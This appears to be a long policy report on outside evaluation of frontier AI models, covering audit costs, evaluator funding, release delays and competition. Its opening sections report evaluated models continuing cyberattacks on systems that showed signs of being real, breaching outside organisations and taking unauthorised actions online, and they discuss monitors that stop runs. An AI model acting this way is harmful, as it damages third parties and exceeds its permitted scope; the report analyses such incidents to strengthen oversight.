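Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in a later assessment. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a similar simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless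 behaviour and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. It warns that the simulated results may not carry over to real systems.

This change matters for the dispute about outsiders because a model that continues its attack after seeing signs that the target is real is dangerous in any environment with a security hole, whoever built it. Anthropic could have solved the problem by choosing more careful partners if a wrong setting had been the whole cause.

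#### The pause and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations, internal and external, on 23 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that both had resumed by 31 August, so the external pause lasted at most 39 days. Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. They should normally run the tests without internet access and check the settings before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since models that cannot reach the intended target tend to look for another way. The prompt must state which systems the model may attack, and a monitor must be able to end a run that goes beyond them.

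Anthropic also now wants evaluators to word the limits as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction still holds if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim about the environment false.

### Whether outside tests are the problem

Developers have a good argument for stricter conditions on outside evaluations. One firm's mistake affected three of the largest AI companies, partly because several of them used the same scenario. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which left little time to check every connection. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

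The low rate of accidents per run offers less comfort than it seems to. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach in 5,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^5,000 ≈ 19 percent.

This is only a rough guide, because the real risk differs between scenarios and four of the six runs came from the same scenario. But it explains why an evaluator could see thousands of uneventful runs and still need a monitor that can stop the next run if it goes wrong.

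Developers' own tests have also failed. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's testing, and according to Reuters, the agent got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, not a connection that a contractor had left open. (Some press accounts, including Engadget's, also link Irregular to an OpenAI incident, but they do not detail its role.) When Anthropic examined its internal evaluations, it found several incorrect settings that its models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

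A sealed environment would not have prevented every incident. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately connected it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

If developers stopped using outside evaluators, they would still have to test the same models with the same safeguards off. The danger would move to the developer's own machines. The engineers there may be better and the monitoring closer, but fewer people would hear about a failure. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection for months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the attacks. Anthropic's own search missed the fourth incident, which it found only in August while collecting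 transcripts for outside review by METR.

The evidence therefore supports strict conditions for anyone who runs a dangerous test, including the developer. Similarly, in a letter about Meta's breach, the office of US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for all evaluations of frontier models, not only those run by contractors (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

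### A test for justified secrecy

Secrecy protects the public when the withheld material would help an attacker and nobody can quickly make it harmless, but it mainly protects the developer when the material would embarrass the company without helping an attacker. Readers cannot examine the material to tell which is the case, but they can ask whether the company would show it to a government official who has a security clearance and works on that kind of danger.

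Showing the material to such an official adds very little risk that a terrorist or a thief will read it, so a refusal suggests that the developer is protecting something else. That may be a legitimate trade secret, but the developer should then defend the secrecy on that ground.

Withholding the nuclear results is easy to justify, because a government agency produced them and knows more about them than Anthropic does. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. Anthropic's decision to withhold transcripts also looks justified on the same principle, although evaluators, not officials, will see them. The transcripts could expose weaknesses in systems that companies were still repairing. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to them and to let its employees share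 confidential information, and it has published the Mythos 5 transcript.

Google passed the test by telling federal authorities about the breaches, but that did not justify its public silence. The test justifies withholding only dangerous details, such as the victims' names and the weaknesses in their systems. Google could have announced that its model had broken into three companies' systems without revealing those details. It compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which researchers report flaws to the affected organisation. That is a good reason to tell the victims first, but a poor reason to keep the public uninformed after Anthropic had described the same kind of failure and Irregular had fixed it.

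The test is hardest to apply when a report does not identify who has seen the full version. The published terms of OpenAI's summer review mention no official with access to the 61 pages, and METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers what OpenAI had redacted. A sentence in the public summary naming a government body that holds the unredacted report would let readers apply the test without revealing any dangerous material.

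## What verification costs and who pays

Anthropic's new conditions for outside cyber tests, such as checking the settings before every evaluation, require staff and equipment. This adds to the cost of verification, which developers already object to. The main expenses are the evaluator's fees, computing time, the developer's staff time, security arrangements, and fixing any problems the audit finds. Developers and evaluators have published few figures for any of these.

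### What each part costs

The price of a thorough audit of a frontier developer does not seem to be public, partly because some of the best-known evaluators work for free. METR did not charge OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face breach, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators' salaries are therefore the best guide to fees. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, citing Business Insider, reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

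METR also says that two reviews it published in 2026 took three weeks each. In one, a METR employee attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system. At METR's top salary, three weeks of one person's pay is about $29,000, so the OpenAI review would have cost only about $58,000 in pay. But both reviews were narrow, and neither covered the company's whole safety case.

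Some figures for computing time have been published, but they are old. In 2022, Stanford researchers compared 30 language models, spending $38,001 on commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time on the others. Most of their tests required short answers, whereas an AI agent may now work on one task for hours. Evaluators do not always pay for computing time themselves. AI companies have given METR access to their models and tokens, the units in which they normally charge customers.

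Developers do not seem to publish how many hours their engineers and lawyers spend on an audit.

The cost of security is also unpublished, and evaluators bear part of it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds developers' secrets has to pay for defences against such attacks, and a small nonprofit cannot spread the expense over many clients.

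Repairs may cost more than the audit. Both three-week reviews found several new vulnerabilities, but nobody has said what it cost to fix them. Whether repairs should count as a cost of the audit is also debatable, since a developer would have to fix a serious flaw sooner or later and may save money by finding it before an attacker does.

### A budget for one audit

Suppose that a large developer undergoes an annual audit at the second of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which takes months of grey-box access. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

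- Twelve evaluators work on the audit for a full year. Each costs $750,000, which is roughly METR's top salary plus half as much again for taxes, benefits, offices and management.
- They run 150,000 tests, slightly more than Anthropic went through in its first review of its cyber evaluations. Each test uses 4 million tokens at $5 per million, or $20.
- The developer's staff spend two hours on the audit for every three that the evaluators spend. That occupies eight people for the year, at $1 million each.
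- Security costs $2 million, for dedicated machines, a supervised office, monitored accounts and a check of the evaluator's own defences.
- The audit finds ten serious problems, and each takes one employee a year to fix.

A small developer with an annual budget of $20 million has a much smaller audit. Two evaluators spend three months on it and run 5,000 tests. The developer's staff spend the same two hours for every three the evaluators work, but each employee costs $600,000 a year. Security costs $250,000. The audit finds two problems, and each takes one employee three months to fix.

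| Cost | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator fees | $9,000,000 | $375,000 |
| Computing time | $3,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's staff time | $8,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Security | $2,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Repairs | $10,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $32,000,000 | $1,225,000 |

Apart from the salary and the rough number of tests, these figures are guesses. They probably favor the objection by overstating the cost, since the large audit uses 100 to 200 times as much evaluator time as either of the three-week reviews. White-box work would raise the large developer's computing bill from $3 million to $4.2 million if a tenth of its tests ran with measuring hooks inside an enclave and took five times as long. The budget leaves out the cost of a delayed release.

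In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) reach a similar amount by a different method. They suggest that AI companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie put this in the same range as the average audit fee for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

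### Who can afford it

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The large audit would cost about 0.05 percent of that, or about 0.5 percent if the true cost were ten times as high. Although AI companies spend enormous sums on chips, a bill of this size would hardly affect whether such a company makes a profit.

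In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead a team of embedded evaluators at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, about six times the budget above. Accenture describes the money's purpose more broadly, as "AI safety", so some of it might go to work other than audits, and an expectation is not a binding commitment. Even so, a company that volunteers an amount like this cannot easily claim that it can't afford an audit.

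Even a reduced audit would take about 6 percent of the small developer's budget, more than 100 times the large developer's share, and the full $32 million audit would cost more than the small developer spends in a year. The burden is uneven partly because a company needs a secure machine and a lawyer however few tests it runs. Security therefore makes up 20 percent of the small developer's audit cost, compared with 6 percent of the large developer's.

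#### Evidence from financial auditing

Financial auditing also costs smaller companies more relative to their revenue. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on a listed company's internal financial controls. In a 2006 report, the US Government Accountability Office found that companies worth more than $1 billion on the stock market paid a median of 13 cents in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14, nearly nine times as much.

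Those figures cover only fees, so the fair comparison is with the first row of the budget. The large AI developer would pay about 1.4 cents in evaluator fees per $100 of revenue, roughly a tenth of what large listed companies paid for their financial audits. The small developer would pay $1.88 per $100 of its budget, somewhat more than small listed companies paid per $100 of revenue. Small companies complained about the cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares from the outside opinion on controls, but not from the audit of their accounts.

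AI auditing could make a similar distinction. Brundage and colleagues recommend their first and lightest level of audit as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and the second level as a near-term goal only for the companies closest to the state of the art.

#### Thresholds in law

Legislators have responded to the cost objection by exempting smaller companies. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028, but only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers above the same revenue threshold.

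A threshold of this kind almost completely answers the small developer's objection, but it is harder on a company just above the line. If that company needed the full $32 million audit, it would spend 6.4 percent of its revenue, while a rival with revenue of $499 million would pay nothing. The company would probably have fewer models and systems to examine, though, and regulators could also scale the audit to a company's size to avoid a sudden jump in cost.

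Revenue is also a rough guide to danger. A new company could raise several billion dollars and train a very capable model before selling anything. It could easily pay for an audit, but a test based on revenue would exempt it. A test based on spending, like the one Koivula and Tlaie use for contributions, would cover it.

### Too few people to do the work

A developer that can afford an audit may still be unable to find anyone to do it. Beth Barnes, chief executive of the evaluator METR, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising a lot of money, according to Business Standard. METR had about 35 employees at the time. CNBC later reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff and quoted Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania, who called evaluators as a group "not robust enough right now".

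On the assumptions above, auditing five large developers would occupy 60 evaluators for a year, which is more than METR's entire staff. METR also does research and investigates incidents, so it could not assign all its people to audits.

Funding for outside evaluators has grown faster than their staff. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. The figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but the increase is clearly large. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

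Larger firms could supply more staff. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, though few of them can be specialists in testing frontier models. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. But its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for instance, how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into the software it writes.

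If developers offered higher fees, they would at first mostly bid up the pay of the same few evaluators. Over several years, higher pay should also attract newcomers, many of them from AI companies. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that such people may still own shares in their old employer that they cannot yet sell. An evaluator in that position could lose money by publishing a damaging report.

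For a large developer, the shortage of auditors is a stronger objection than the price of an audit, but it applies mainly to a rule requiring deep audits of every developer at once. The shortage is a reason to start with the most capable developers and to announce the requirement well in advance. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract to one another, so that a firm with good biologists but no security experts could still take part.

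### Who should pay the evaluator

If the developer pays, it can usually also decide whether to hire the same evaluator again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an evaluator's worry about publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Losing a large fee would matter far more to a small evaluator than to a large firm. A $9 million fee would have equalled two-thirds of METR's contributions in 2024, but about 0.01 percent of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year.

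But a large firm may have other business with the company it audits. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and Tom's Guide reports that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The best-known precedent for their concern is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. Accenture could similarly lose more than the evaluation fee if it angered Anthropic.

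Rules can reduce this pressure without changing who pays. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and standardise the terms of engagement so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Koivula and Tlaie would make evaluators who work with a single AI company rotate after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation is difficult while there are so few evaluators, and each new one needs time to learn how the company works.

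#### A fund or a levy

With a shared fund, developers don't pay their evaluators directly. In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, AI companies would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum would help set it up and provide the initial funding.

The plan's weakness is that contributions are voluntary. A company that supplied a third of the fund's income could threaten to leave after a harsh report, and one that never joined would pay nothing while its rivals paid. A levy required by law would fix both problems. At 0.05 percent, it would not be a heavy burden, since a company that spent $200 billion on AI infrastructure would owe $100 million. Anthropic said in its Accenture announcement that it thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reports,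 so it does not regard its present arrangement as a permanent solution.

#### Philanthropy

Donations have paid for much of the verification work so far. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for joint work on testing frontier models, according to RAND (2024). METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction, according to its fundraising page.

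This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and has long warned about AI. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit. That is true, but it means that funding evaluators through donations cannot by itself make them look independent to people who distrust the whole field.

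Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale that governments want. A donor that stops giving after three years would be a serious problem for a law that requires an audit every year.

#### The state

Governments can fund evaluators or employ them. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. State money frees evaluators from relying on the companies but makes them depend on politicians, who may want the industry to grow or may cut the budget. An evaluator would need funding that lasts beyond one government to publish unwelcome findings without fear.

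A government can also license evaluators while developers pay them. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes government-licensed "independent verification organisations", which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff". A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 includes such organisations, and California's governor signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both California bills.

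A licence gives evaluators something to lose if they are too lenient, which partly offsets their fear of losing a client. Licensing works only if the government checks evaluators' work and is willing to revoke licences. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, kept its licence until after Enron had collapsed.

Evaluators paid by an independent source still depend on developers for access. METR takes no money from frontier developers, but it needs their permission to see internal models and records, and NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided. Developers can decline to invite back even an evaluator they do not fund. To make evaluators fully independent, a fund or a government would therefore need the power to choose the auditor and to require the developer to grant access.

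## Whether verification slows a developer against its competitors

Even if a fund or a government pays the evaluator, the developer loses time. The $32 million budget for a large developer's audit left out the cost of a delayed release, which could exceed the budget itself. Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year comes to $5 billion every four weeks. If a new model would raise sales by 5 percent, delaying it four weeks would lose the company $250 million in sales, nearly eight times the audit budget. The 5 percent is a guess, and some customers would buy a month later, but a competitor could win the others in the meantime.

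### Where the delay comes from

Verification can hold up a release at five stages. First, lawyers for the developer and the evaluator have to agree on confidentiality, publication and redactions. Engineers then prepare the model, which may mean making a helpful-only version and setting up secure accounts. The evaluator runs the tests. The developer reads the findings and may dispute some of them; Brundage and colleagues want every audit to include a formal opportunity to correct factual errors. Finally, the developer fixes the problems, and someone has to test the repaired model.

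The table gives an invented schedule for one model, in business days. The 20 days of testing come from the European code of practice, and the other figures are guesses.

| Stage | Developer starts when the model is ready | Developer prepares in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating access | 15 | 0 |
| Preparing the model | 3 | 1 |
| Testing | 20 | 5 |
| Disputing findings | 5 | 2 |
| Fixing problems | 10 | 10 |
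| Total | 53 | 18 |

A developer that starts arranging verification only when the model is ready waits more than ten weeks. If it already has a standing contract and lets the evaluator test a nearly finished version while training continues, the wait falls to 18 days, 10 of which go on repairs. The evaluator then needs only five days to check the final version, and there is less to dispute because it has already reported most of the problems. The developer's own tests might have found some of the same problems, in which case it would have spent that time on repairs anyway.

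### Checks before, during and after release

Many checks do not have to finish before a release. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. They also recommend reviews after major events, including new releases and serious incidents. An auditor can examine a company's security or decision-making at any time, so only the review of a new model is likely to delay a release.

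Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one with each new model. When Anthropic sends a report for outside review, it asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but no release has to wait for them. The drawback is that reviewers may criticise a model that people have already been using for months. Checks before release are therefore most valuable when the company could not undo the harm, for example if it planned to publish the weights.

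Some tests take too long for any developer to wait for the results. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished (Anthropic, 2026). A developer can still use a trial like this to work out what safeguards its next model needs.

Delay does more damage if it accumulates from one model to the next. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 12 weeks and puts each one through a four-week check. If its researchers work on the next model during the check, every release comes four weeks late, but the developer never falls further behind. If they have to wait for the check to end, each model takes 16 weeks, and after four models the developer is 16 weeks behind. Evaluations need little computing power compared with training, so most research can usually continue. An exception is when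 a check finds a fault in the training method, since the next model would have it too.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also gives the count of 17.

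If a developer finishes a model, then holds it back for a four-week check while its competitors carry on, the check uses up

28 days ÷ 49 days ≈ 57 percent

of a typical lead. If the check runs alongside the last weeks of training, it may use up none. If the evaluator needs one more week for the final version, it uses up 14 percent.

A four-week delay would have used up the entire lead of some models. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, led for exactly four weeks before GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it. But GPT-5.4 Pro is also an OpenAI model, so the company would have lost a much smaller share of its own lead. Three of the six longest leads in Epoch's data also ended when another model from the same developer overtook the leader. OpenAI held the top place for 194 consecutive days with o1-mini and then o1, and four weeks is 14 percent of that.

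The example also treats any lead as important, however small. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.1 points every four weeks. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with a confidence interval of 158.4 to 170.3, and led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. ProPakistani, however, reported an Epoch ranking with Fable 5 one point ahead. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds new benchmarks and models, so a lead this small may disappear at the next update.

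Customers also care about price, reliability and the software they have already built around a model, and few would change suppliers every seven weeks. If every developer waited four weeks, their leads would be as long as before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. The model still led for almost a year, although it had fewer close competitors than a new model has today.

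### How long evaluators have had

Reported testing times have mostly been much shorter than four weeks. Testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 took a week or less. In 2026, SecureBio tested Astra in four business days, and Irregular's cyber evaluations typically took 48 to 72 hours. METR cautioned in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model.

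Even if the developers had held their models back throughout these tests, a week's delay would have been only 14 percent of the median lead, and a three-day delay 6 percent. The real delay was probably smaller, because a company can finish its own tests and prepare the launch while the outside testers work. So there is little sign that outside testing has slowed releases much so far.

These short tests do not show that a thorough check would be equally harmless. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place and what it covers, according to Brundage and colleagues. SecureBio's shortage of time led to a weaker test instead of a later release. A rule guaranteeing evaluators 20 business days would shift some of that burden back to the developer.

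### A game between two developers

A developer may want everyone to verify their models and still be unwilling to go first. Suppose that two developers, A and B, share profits of 100 equally. Verification costs a developer 1 and delays its release by four weeks. If only one of them verifies, the other releases sooner and takes 15 of the verified developer's profits. Each unverified release costs each developer 10 on average, because an accident at either one would frighten customers and bring stricter laws.

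| | B verifies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A verifies | A gets 49, B gets 49 | A gets 24, B gets 55 |
| A skips | A gets 55, B gets 24 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A and B each earn 49 if both verify and 30 if both skip, so they would rather both verify. But if B verifies, A can raise its profits from 49 to 55 by skipping. If B skips, A still earns more by skipping, 30 instead of 24. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 30 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

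In general, let *s* be the profit a developer takes by releasing first, *c* the cost of verification, and *h* the harm its own unverified release does to it. Skipping gains it

*s* + *c* − *h* = 15 + 1 − 10 = 6,

whatever the other developer does. A common rule with a fine of 7 for skipping would make verification the better choice for both. A would then get 48 by skipping while B verified, less than the 49 it gets by verifying.

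A quicker check could have the same effect without a rule. If the delay fell from four weeks to one, and the profit from releasing first fell in proportion, *s* would be 3.75 and a developer that skipped the check would lose 5.25. Testing during training shortens the delay, so it also reduces the incentive to cheat.

Developers also release models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each verifies until the other skips verification, and then never verifies again. A developer that skips gains 6 once, but in every later round it gets 30 instead of 49, a loss of 19. With these numbers, a developer does at least as well by verifying if the chance of another round is 24 percent or more. But each developer must be able to tell whether the other verified, which is hard without some outside check. This supports the 2020 argument that verifiable claims could ease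 competitive pressure.

#### A competitor outside the rule

If a third developer, C, operates in a country that does not apply the rule, its unverified releases cost A and B 10 each, as before. With no rule, all three skip verification, and A and B get 50 − 30 = 20 each. If the rule binds only A and B, each gets 50 − 1 − 10 = 39, minus whatever profit it loses to C. A and B are still better off with the rule if C takes less than 19 from each. If C takes more, both would prefer no rule.

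A country can make foreign companies verify the models they sell there, which limits what C can take from A and B at home. But it cannot easily control what C sells in other countries or supplies to C's own government.

### What developers have said

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The company added that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm rather than a developer, warned that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's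 position as global leader.

OpenAI's letter doesn't estimate the delay or mention audits. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's preference for federal law makes some sense in the game, since a wider rule covers more competitors. But no such federal law existed, so defeating the bill would leave no binding rule for the time being. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

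Anthropic has explained more precisely how competition could put a cautious developer at a disadvantage. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

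Anthropic argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it concedes that this had not yet happened. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

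This argument against pausing unilaterally applies less strongly to outside checks. A check can have a fixed end date, while a pause lasts until the developer has solved a safety problem, which could take years. In the same revision, Anthropic added outside review of its Risk Reports. It also made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same, but warned that it would often lack the information to know whether they were. Outside verification of those competitors could supply that information.

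By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for a common rule. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a threshold of computing power, and government authority to block unsafe ones. The Decoder reports that the accompanying proposal would give covered developers six months to hire at least one independent evaluator. Such a rule might also suit a company that already pays for outside checks, because its competitors would have to start paying too. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't make a common rule less effective against the dilemma.

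### The argument from foreign competition

American developers' strongest version of the argument concerns China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it, and it warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. On this view, if a law slowed American companies but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose influence over those rules, which would matter far more than lost sales.

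A single four-week check would leave American developers well ahead of their Chinese competitors. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A four-week delay is about 13 percent of the average gap and 23 percent of the smallest. More recent scores suggest that the gap has not closed. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was six months older.

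Repeated delays would be more serious. If a four-week check held up the start of every new model, the developer in the earlier example would fall 16 weeks behind in little over a year. That is more than half the average gap and nearly as long as the smallest one. Epoch AI reports that the gap is also smaller for models whose weights anyone can download, averaging four months since January 2026. A sensible law would let developers train the next model while evaluators test the last one.

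The index also compares public releases, so it does not measure either country's lead in unreleased or military systems. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. A four-week check does not reduce their computing power. If an audit finds a weakness in how a company protects its weights, fixing it could preserve more of the lead than moving four weeks faster would.

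A rule that covered both the United States and China would answer the objection best, but neither government seemed keen on slowing down when Amodei publicly called for it in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. These reactions don't rule out a narrower agreement on testing, which would not require either country to limit its progress.

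### Whether checking saves time later

Advocates of verification reply that fixing a model after release also takes time. A US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after their launch, ProPakistani reports. ProPakistani does not say that an outside check would have prevented the suspension, but the case shows that a developer can lose time after a release as well as before it.

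The time saved is unlikely to justify a long check by itself. Suppose that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix before release and eight weeks afterwards, with the model off the market. An outside check finds the flaw 70 percent of the time when there is one. If one model in ten has such a flaw, the check saves an average of

0.1 × 0.7 × (8 − 2) = 0.42 weeks,

or about three days. That would pay for a check that delays the release by two days, but not one that delays it by four weeks. To break even on time alone, a four-week delay would require 95 percent of models to have a serious flaw. The better reason for a long check is that it may prevent harm to other people, which does not appear in the developer's schedule.

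Customers might also pay more for a verified model. Brundage and colleagues say that investors, insurers and users need reliable ways to check a company's safeguards, and recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements. In the two-developer game, a developer would verify if doing so brought in more than 6 in extra sales. Whether customers would pay that much is uncertain. A hospital or a defence ministry might insist on an audit, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails probably would not. A purchasing rule would make the benefit certain, at least for companies that sell to the government.

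### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same month that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in taking on embedded evaluators (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

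These statements weaken the objection to delay but do not remove it. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two for safety work. Someone who wants that much time has little reason to object to a four-week check that applies to everyone. But he also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and insisted that China must not overtake them. He expected voluntary coordination to work better once embedded evaluators made it verifiable. He also wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

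Altman did not commit OpenAI to the whole plan either. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither his statement nor Elon Musk's fully endorsed it, and that major AI companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A check before release would fit that approach, since it delays the product while research continues. It would do less about the risks of models that a company uses internally. For those models, an embedded evaluator could start work long before any release date.

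## What developers granted and withheld in 2026

Developers that let evaluators into their offices in 2026 addressed their own objections through contract terms that set which files evaluators could open, whom they could question and what they could publish. OpenAI's terms are documented for two reviews that summer and four agreements in November. In October, Anthropic was still working out the terms for its first embedded evaluator.

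### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate, eight days after it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract, started work at OpenAI the same evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

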